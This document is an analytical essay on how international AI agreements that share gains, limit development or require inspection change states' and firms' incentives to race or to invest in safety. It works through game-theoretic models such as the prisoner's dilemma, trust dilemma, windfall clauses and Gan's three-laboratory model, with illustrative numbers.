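# How international AI cooperation agreements affect investment in AI control and safety

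## The agreements, the investment and the basic strategic problem

In international AI cooperation agreements, states agree on how they will develop highly capable AI systems, who will gain from them, or how to manage their dangers. Researchers, campaigners and some governments have proposed many such agreements since 2023, mostly to improve safety. Signing one changes a state's incentives in ways that can improve or worsen safety, depending on the terms. A country that expects a share of the gains no matter who develops the systems first has less reason to neglect safety in order to be first. But it also has less reason to pay for safety measures if it expects other countries to pay for them.

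An agreement can contain four kinds of term. Benefit sharing gives other countries part of the gains from advanced AI, as money, access to models, computing power or technology. Limits on development restrict or forbid certain systems. Joint or matched safety research commits the parties to pool their work or match one another's spending. Inspection lets each party check whether the others are keeping their promises.

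*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews draft agreements and finds that most set their limits by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ operations, in a treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI, which is 10,000 times higher. Some drafts add a higher threshold above which only a shared international laboratory may build models, and in one of these the laboratory would also do safety research. The paper recommends compulsory audits above a compute threshold, overseen by a network of government safety institutes with the power to pause development.

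As of December 2026, no major binding agreement between governments that shares AI's gains, caps its development or commits states to safety spending is in operation. There are shared principles and voluntary promises, including the OECD's AI principles and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. There is also a shared scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States. They found that most risk management was still voluntary. Government safety institutes have spread to more countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The nearest thing to pooled safety research is the British-led Alignment Project, which Canada's AI Safety Institute and several companies also support,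 as the trade publication Capacity reported. In November 2026 six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which sets no common risk limits (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The same month, the UN Secretary-General asked for a global framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

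### Safety investment and its size

Safety investment means the money, compute, staff and time used to lower the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a loss of control or other AI disaster that destroys every party's gains, not only those of the party that caused it. Control is the part of safety investment that keeps people able to oversee, correct and stop an AI system.

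Time belongs on that list because a developer that holds a model back for three months of testing may spend very little on the tests and still lose its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models safety as a tax on capability, because checks and staged releases reduce risk but slow progress. For a state in a close race, this tax could easily be the largest part of its safety investment, although it would not appear in any budget.

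Published budgets cover a small part of the rest. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, but did not state how many years the money covers. The same package put £165 million into biosecurity and £130 million into two cyber-defence projects. Those sums are more for protecting Britain against misuse of AI than for keeping AI systems under control, so whether they count as investment in AI control and safety depends on the definition. The AI Security Institute says its own research grants total more than £15 million.

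American figures are smaller and vary by source. The main body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, put CAISI's fiscal 2026 allocation at $10 million. NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put it at $11.0 million in *NIST Budget Update*, and a request for $28.0 million in fiscal 2027 was before Congress in June. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the operating budget at $15 million and said CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. Not all of this is safety investment as defined above, since NIST's stated purposes for the requested increase include American "technological and marketplace dominance" as well as testing for cyber and biological threats.

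Only proxy measures are available for the companies' investment in safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) analysed the titles of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. However, blog posts and indexed papers are different units, a growing product business can lower the share without any cut in safety work, and a count of titles measures neither compute nor delay. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded the companies' conduct. It ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which come from three different continents.

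For scale, Bengio and colleagues put announced investment in data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars. The comparison is loose, but the gap is so wide that better accounting would probably not close it. The poor records also mean that if two governments agreed to double their safety investment, outsiders could not work out the starting point from public accounts.

### A race between two countries

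*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a model simple enough to solve by hand to explain why a government would underspend on reducing a danger to its own population. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets AGI first.

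The first country receives A and the other receives B, so the gain from being first is A − B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

These variables have no set values in the RAND model. If A is 100, B is 20, x is one quarter and c is 15, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first in each cell.

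| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 25, 65 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 65, 25 | 45, 45 |

If Country 2 keeps to the baseline, Country 1 gets 65 by accelerating and 60 by keeping to the baseline. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 45 by accelerating and 25 by keeping to the baseline. Country 1 therefore does better by accelerating in either case, and so does Country 2. Both accelerate and get 45 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. Both countries would prefer 60 each, but neither can bring that about alone.

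An externality, meaning harm to others that a party ignores when making a decision, keeps the countries from the better outcome. When Country 1 accelerates alone, it gains 20 in expected prize and bears 15 in added risk, for a net gain of 5. Country 2 bears another 15 in added risk, which Country 1 ignores. (Country 2 also loses 20 in expected prize, but this is a transfer to Country 1.) Total payoffs fall from 120 to 90. If Country 1 weighed the full 30 in added risk against its gain of 20, it would stay at the baseline. A country that holds back gives up the 20, while half of the safety benefit goes to the other country.

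### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The table above is a prisoner's dilemma: each side gains by racing whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than under mutual restraint. In the RAND model that happens whenever

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the temptation, the expected prize a country gains by accelerating. In the example, it is 20, and the cost is 15.

If c rises to 30 and nothing else changes, mutual restraint still gives each country 60, but accelerating alone gives only 50, mutual acceleration gives 30, and holding back alone gives 10. Each country now prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and still prefers to accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are therefore both Nash equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game; others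 call it a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

The case for the prisoner's dilemma depends on how much a country gains by being first. Being first could bring influence over standards, new markets and military advantage, and Abraham and colleagues argue that if Washington and Beijing both judge these benefits to outweigh the risks, they are locked into acceleration. They cite estimates that put AI's economic value as high as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. But the incentive to race comes only from the extra value of being first rather than second, and these estimates cover the value of AI as a whole, much of which would also reach a country that adopts the technology second.

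*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would yield the most economic growth. Adding destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike made the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could emerge only after Root added cumulative existential and systemic risks, which correspond to c.

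*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for the trust dilemma from the same premises used to justify a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing depends on the assumption that the first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage, strong enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. The paper argues that three dangers follow from this assumption. First, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. Second, a system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to develop methods of control. Third, the few people in charge of a controlled system could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

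If that is right, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint even for the winner. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the ranking with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They chose these numbers to fit the argument, so the numbers are not evidence for it. The argument depends on the claim that a lone winner would fare badly, which a government confident in its engineers and its constitution would reject.

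The argument also depends on how quickly AI spreads. Katzke and Futerman allow that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, the leader may never gain a decisive military advantage. Both the prize and the danger would then be smaller, but it is unclear which would shrink more. The RAND model cannot settle this because it treats the prize and the danger as independent, an acknowledged simplification. *The Manhattan Trap* still seems to have the stronger case on the narrower point that a prize large enough to justify a desperate race brings correspondingly large dangers.

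### Which beliefs change the game

Roussel and colleagues model the dispute to find thresholds. In their model, two states each choose to race, accepting a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if they win, or to pause for maximum safety. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing at W = 1 and does as well as the winner at W = 0. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. The last term, σ, is uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI, and the higher it is, the less a speed advantage matters.

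For two equally capable rivals, their formulas give these thresholds.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Mutual pause is stable if C exceeds | Pausing alone is rational if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the lower threshold both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the two thresholds they face a trust dilemma. Above the upper one each pauses regardless of what the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. In the first row, where the winner's advantage W is 1, defeat is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −C. A state that considers subjection to its rival as bad as human extinction therefore has a C of 0 and races. The trust dilemma begins once catastrophe is worse than defeat by about 1.6 times the difference in value between defeat and victory. Cutting W to 0.7 leaves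 that ratio unchanged, but defeat is then worth 0.3 and is closer in value to victory, so the C needed for a stable mutual pause falls by about half, from 1.6 to 0.8.

Unequal rivals need different values of C before they will join a mutual pause. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, it will join at any positive C. The laggard needs a C of about 3.6, because racing recklessly is its only realistic way to win. At a C of 2, the laggard races and the leader pauses anyway, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. This suggests that the state that needs persuading or compensating is often the one behind.

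In the model, one state still wins even when both pause. The model therefore describes a slow, careful race better than an outright ban, under which nobody would win.

Governments are also harder to restrain if they think AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, and each side earns smaller returns along the way. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, those interim returns carry more weight, and restraint can hold even where the final stakes form a prisoner's dilemma. In the example where c is 15, the temptation exceeds the cost by 5. With a 90 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, restraint holds if it earns about 0.6 more per round than racing would. If that chance is 50 per cent, restraint must earn 5 more.

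A distant AGI can instead make restraint harder to sustain. This happens when c already exceeds the temptation but racing earns more in the meantime, as seems to be true of commercial AI at present, because the everyday profits from moving fast outweigh a remote disaster.

Repetition also lets countries punish each other for accelerating. In one version, both keep to the baseline until either accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. That threat can sustain restraint, but only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

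All these quantities are beliefs, and the two governments may not share them. Suppose one puts c at 15 and the other at 30. The first faces a prisoner's dilemma and will accelerate. The second would rather cooperate, but if it knows the first's estimate it will accelerate too, because holding back alone is its worst outcome. The less worried government's belief then determines what both do. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising, citing expert statements, the creation of safety institutes, and polls in which about 60 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 to 2025 and is American or British, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders weigh the risk.

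### Shared gains or assurance

The two games call for different agreements. In a trust dilemma, a state holds back if it is confident enough that the other will too. Under the RAND payoffs, the probability of the other's restraint must exceed the temptation divided by c, which is two thirds when the temptation is 20 and c is 30. Under the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, it need only exceed one ninth. Katzke and Futerman therefore hold that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, especially since a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. Under their assumptions, inspection and a record of kept promises would be enough, and neither state would have to give away any of the gains.

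In a prisoner's dilemma the same ratio is above one. With c at 15, it is 20 divided by 15. No probability can be that high, so Country 1 would accelerate even if it were certain that Country 2 would hold back. In a one-time choice, inspection without penalties would not change Country 1's decision, because it can only reassure Country 1 about Country 2's restraint. The agreement has to change the payoffs, either by penalising acceleration or by shrinking the gap between winning and losing.

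Sharing the gains does the latter. Suppose the countries agree that whoever gets AGI first will pay 12 to the other. The winner then keeps 88, the loser receives 32, and the gap falls from 80 to 56. The temptation drops to 14, just below the cost of 15. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but each side must still be 93 per cent sure that the other is holding back. If the payment rises to 25, the required confidence falls to 50 per cent. Within the model, the more of the prize the countries agree to share, the less certain each needs to be that the other is holding back. The calculation assumes, however, that the loser trusts the winner to pay.

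## Sharing the prize so that winning matters less

The main argument that sharing AI's gains makes AI safer has four premises. The first is that the prize, meaning the extra value that goes to whoever leads in AI, gives countries a reason to move faster. The second is that moving faster makes AI less safe. The third is that sharing the prize weakens the reason to move faster. The fourth is that countries believe the winner will share what it promised. The argument also assumes that the prize can be divided, which is probably its weakest point.

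### How large a share is enough

Suppose two countries are competing for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and there is a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If one of them cuts corners on safety, its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent and the risk of catastrophe rises to 20 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative. If the loser gets nothing, the expected payoffs are:

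- careful: 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45
- cutting corners: 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56

Cutting corners is advantageous even though it doubles the risk of catastrophe. Now suppose an agreement gives the loser a fraction L of the prize (the loser's share) and the winner keeps the rest.

- careful: 0.9 × [0.5(1 − L) + 0.5L] × 100 = 45
- cutting corners: 0.8 × [0.7(1 − L) + 0.3L] × 100 = 56 − 32L

A careful country still expects 45, because it is as likely to receive the payment as to make it. A country that cuts corners is more likely to make the payment than to receive it, so its expected payoff falls as L rises, reaching 45 when L is 11/32, or about 34 per cent. Above that level, a careful country has the higher expected payoff.

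The winner would still keep nearly twice as much as the loser. An equal split would remove the reward for speed, but a smaller share for the loser is enough because the country also fears the catastrophe. If cutting corners raised the risk only from 10 to 12 per cent, the loser's share would have to be 47 per cent, so a government that thinks its shortcuts are harmless needs something close to an equal split before it will give them up. If cutting corners raised the risk to 20 per cent but the chance of winning only to 60 per cent, a share of 19 per cent would be enough.

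The calculation so far assumes that the rival is careful. If the rival instead cuts corners, and the risk is 30 per cent when both countries do, then cutting corners is worth 35 and staying careful is worth 24 + 32L. The threshold is again 34 per cent, so above it neither country has to trust the other to be careful. In the RAND model, by contrast, each country still needed some confidence in the other even with sharing, because the added risk is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already racing therefore adds no further risk by racing too.

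Roussel and colleagues' formulas give a similar figure. When two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, a mutual pause becomes stable once the winner's advantage W falls to about 0.39, even if catastrophe is no worse than total defeat. If each state cares only about its own part of the prize, this value of W corresponds to a loser's share of about 38 per cent.

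All these figures rise if countries doubt that the winner will pay. A promise that the winner is as likely to break as to keep is worth half as much as a certain one, so the countries in the first example would have to promise 69 per cent to get the same effect as a certain 34 per cent.

### Whether prizes make people reckless

Laboratory experiments give some support to the premise that a prize for winning encourages risky speed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cite earlier experiments in which people often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner. In their own experiment, pairs of participants played at least five rounds. In each round, a participant chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave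 a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised that participant's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, participants were much more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Participants who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

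If fear of falling behind drives recklessness, an agreement that reduces the losses from falling behind should make competitors less reckless. The experiment did not test this, because every pair competed under the same rules for the same prize. The setback also harmed only the person who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

The link between speed and safety has less direct evidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that developing general AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, and that a race would divert time and resources from safety research. This is plausible, but the calculations above depend heavily on the size of the effect, which nobody has measured.

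### The leader's safety in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works as intended, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works as intended, and 0 if there is a disaster.

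The e stands for enmity, which runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team that would get nothing from a rival's success has an enmity of 1 even if it bears its rivals no ill will. Giving the loser a share of the prize therefore lowers enmity. If the winner keeps two thirds of the prize and the loser gets one third, and each cares only about its own share, losing is worth half as much as winning and enmity is 0.5.

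Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s. If the second team lets it win, the second team expects (1 − e)s. To overtake, the second team must make up its deficit in capability by taking more risk, so its own safety must be just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost s − Δ. The second team prefers to stay behind as long as

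s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, because the second team would rather share in a safe success than gamble on overtaking.

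Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. But sharing technologies can also help the second team catch up. Under their formula, if sharing halves both enmity and the lead, Δ/e stays the same and nobody is safer. Sharing money avoids this problem unless the recipient spends it on catching up.

### What rivals know about each other

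Armstrong and colleagues also compared three states of knowledge. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams, where a higher µ means that capability matters more in the race and shortcuts matter less.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
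| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk whenever there is any. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about where they stand in the race. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". A leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has no particular reason to think a small cut in safety will decide the race.

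This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. If it held more generally, it would be a problem for international agreements, because inspection shows each side how close the other is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) adapted the model to two states and let luck affect who wins. Revealing capabilities then makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead is nearly decisive.

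The case for openness is clearer in models where the race unfolds over time. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes two firms that raise the risk of a shared disaster as they scale up their technology. When each firm learns of the other's progress late, it stays too optimistic about the profits from further scaling and scales to a more dangerous level. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to both keep to a cautious pace. The results probably differ from those of *Racing to the Precipice* because the teams in that model choose only once. With more information, they can see that a gamble is worth taking, but they have no later round in which to reward a rival for holding back. An agreement between states would run for years, so the newer models are probably the better guide.

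Sharing some safety information may still speed up rivals. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after finding evidence of it. The warning also gives others some indication of how far the laboratory has got, and a rival may respond by making its next investment sooner. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Laboratories would presumably lose less by warning others if the prize were smaller, though Ding does not model that.

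### Adding a promise to share

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a commitment by AI firms to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this commitment to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, so that the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. Firms get some satisfaction from the donations whoever makes them, and "donation enmity" (d) measures how far this falls short of keeping the money. A firm with a d of 0 values donated money as much as its own profit, while a firm with a d of 1 values it no more than a disaster.

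Since winner and loser value the donated part equally, only the part that the winner keeps is worth racing for. Enmity shrinks to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

and the leader's safety is its lead divided by this smaller number, again with a maximum of 1.

In the earlier example, the leader had a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a safety of 0.4. If d is 0.2 and the firms pledge 65 per cent of the prize, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can be completely safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87. It gives away most of the prize, but it values the donations almost as much as the money it keeps, and it no longer has a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. Bova and colleagues found this pattern widely. Firms gain more by signing when the race is more dangerous, because each gives up part of a prize it would probably have lost in a disaster.

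The result holds only if every competitor signs, because the clause doesn't take effect otherwise. This rule prevents a firm from staying out and keeping a whole windfall while its rivals hold back, but it also lets any one firm block the clause. Firms must also care enough about where the money goes. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2 face a 23 per cent risk of disaster without a clause. If they sign before knowing their capabilities, only a pledge of the entire windfall guarantees full safety, because the two might turn out to be almost level. They gain from such a pledge only if d is no higher than about 0.4.

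Firms that already know their capabilities can choose a pledge just large enough for full safety. The leader then gains whenever d is below 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety without the clause. This limit is at least 0.5, so the leader accepts a wider range of causes than it would without that knowledge. A leader so far ahead that it is already completely safe does not gain, because it has no risk to remove and would only be giving money away. Leaders will want to weaken a generous clause that they signed earlier, though Bova and colleagues found that they usually still prefer it to having no clause.

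In a treaty, the money would go to the other country instead of to charity, which the formulas can represent as a common pot. Two countries that care only about their own gains and split the pot equally have an enmity of 1 and a d of 0.5. With a µ of 2, the risk of disaster without an agreement is 42 per cent and each country's expected payoff is 0.29. If they put the whole prize into the pot, the risk falls to zero and each country's expected payoff rises to 0.5.

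This result is encouraging, but the model's assumptions strongly favour it. In the model, the leader's safety responds sharply to enmity, so even a moderate pledge can have a large effect. Capabilities are also fixed, so no country spends less on safety work because it expects to gain from another country's. O'Keefe and colleagues also warned that a firm with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and a country with a windfall would be even harder to hold to its pledge.

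### Three racing laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, worked out how much of the danger in a race comes from the prize and how much comes from each party's disregard for the others' losses. In the model, three AI firms in one country each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent of computing power. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one firm wins half of the industry's value as a prize, and all three divide the other half equally. A firm that is a year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win the prize.

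Slower development reduces danger in this model because safety research has more time to build up knowledge before each new level of capability. But it also prolongs everyone's exposure to systems already in use. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and the firms would have no reason to slow down even if they acted together.

Gan calculates how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a firm will accept it. (Hazard is roughly the probability of catastrophe, as long as that is small.) This amount is the firm's hurdle, and for a racing firm it is

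Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of firms, here 3. The monthly discount rate r is 0.25 per cent, which is how much less the same gains are worth if they arrive a month later. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a firm's odds of winning, and is 0.075. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, 0.5.

The formula follows from the effect of a month's delay on one firm. The firm loses r to discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N in chances of winning. In return, the delay reduces the hazard from that firm's own systems, which produce one Nth of the industry's hazard. The hurdle for the industry-wide reduction in hazard at a given pace is therefore N times the firm's private loss.

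With Gan's values, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. The contest for the prize contributes 7.5 percentage points and discounting contributes 0.25. The remaining 0.5 is the hazard externality, which arises because each firm ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. A common rule that maximised the three firms' joint value would leave only the discounting component, a hurdle of 0.25 per cent a month, because one of the firms wins the prize at any pace and the rule counts all three firms' losses.

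| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, prize is half of industry value | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, prize is a quarter of industry value | 4.5 | 8.4% | 49% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The case with the smaller prize comes from an appendix in which Gan tests how sensitive the results are to the assumptions. It also shows the effect of partial sharing. If the three firms agreed to divide half the prize equally, only a quarter of the industry's value would be left to race for, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. Dividing the other half as well would have the same effect as removing the contest, and the risk would fall to 12 per cent. Sharing the first half of the prize therefore lowers the risk by 26 percentage points and sharing the second half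 lowers it by another 37, so a cautious, partial agreement may reduce the risk less than hoped.

Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. That figure overstates the importance of the prize because it depends on removing the contest before the externality. If the firms first take full account of the hazard they create while still competing for the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent. The order matters because the contest and the externality multiply each other's effects. A firm that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates behaves as though the rewards for speed were three times as large. An agreement that made each party answer for the others' losses could therefore remove more than half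 of the excess danger without sharing any of the prize.

Gan did not estimate these inputs from data. The 75 per cent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the contest's average contribution falls from 65 to 44 per cent. Gan also assumed that racing firms spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The contest dominates the 8.3 per cent hurdle mostly because of that choice. If the whole period would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ produces that share.

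Applying the results to countries requires further assumptions. The firms in the model count only their own lost value, and a government that also counted its citizens' lives would have a stronger reason to slow down. But it might also want military advantages that a firm would not count. With two racing firms instead of three, the model gives a risk of 53 per cent.

The model is more useful for showing which kinds of agreement change the incentive to race. In September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan finds that the accord leaves the hurdle unchanged because it neither shares the prize nor limits speed. Restraint by one firm alone does somewhat better. If one firm slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability from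 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent.

Researchers at the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy are more hopeful about such restraint. In their model, rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every firm gets regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is small. Sharing the prize could therefore make rivals less inclined to slow down when one party does, although all of them would be racing less to begin with.

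### Whether dominance can be shared

Bova and colleagues assume that the prize is divisible and fungible, and Gan's prize is commercial. That assumption is reasonable for profits, access to models and computing power, which all come in amounts that a treaty could specify. But if leadership in AI allowed one country to disarm another, it is hard to see what giving the loser 34 per cent of that military and political dominance would mean. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that a new technology could shift power so suddenly that it makes little sense to treat the outcome as bargaining over shares of a prize.

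In the corner-cutting example, if only 30 of the prize's 100 points are money and the rest is dominance that stays with the winner, no payment is large enough to make care worthwhile. Even if the winner hands over all the money, cutting corners is worth 46.4 and being careful is worth 45. If the whole prize is transferable but the loser is also subjected, which it values at −40, defeat becomes worse than catastrophe, which is worth 0. The payment needed to make care worthwhile then rises from 34 to 61.

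Some officials may rank the outcomes that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" could return, with governments accepting a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this attitude would be an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out. Public rhetoric also suggests this ranking, though slogans are poor evidence of what a government would trade for safety. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Emery-Xu and colleagues quote President Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world.

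Experts disagree about whether AI would bring dominance. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence reliable enough to cancel a nuclear deterrent. They also report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligent system, and others' view that espionage would soon erase any lead. If the sceptics are right, most of the prize is money, so a sharing agreement can cover most of it. If they are wrong, the agreement doesn't cover dominance, the part of the prize that matters most to governments, and the winner may also be too strong for anyone to force it to pay what it agreed to.

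Countries could instead share control of the technology. A joint project has no national winner, so the parties would not have to decide what dominance is worth or trust a victor to hand it over. But they would have to agree on who directs the project, and each would have to give up building its own systems. Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research face some of the same obstacles as the plans for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War.

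## Who pays for safety when the gains are shared

Sharing the gains from AI can also weaken the incentive to invest in safety. A country that will keep only part of the gains gets only part of the return on its safety spending but still pays the full cost. This encourages free riding, in which countries spend too little on safety because others bear part of the harm or will pay for the protection.

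### The leader's return on safety spending

Take a prize of 100 again, and suppose one country is sure to win it. Each unit of safety spending costs 1 and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points, so it adds 1.5 to the expected value of the prize. The two countries together gain by buying it. But if the loser's share is L, the leader receives only

1.5(1 − L)

from each unit. It will pay for the unit alone only if this is more than 1, which requires L to be below one third. At a loser's share of 40 per cent, a unit is worth 0.9 to the leader and 0.6 to the follower, so neither will buy it alone.

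In the corner-cutting example, a country has reason to stop cutting corners only if the loser's share is above about 34 per cent. With these numbers, no share both stops corner-cutting during the race and keeps the leader paying for safety once it is clearly ahead.

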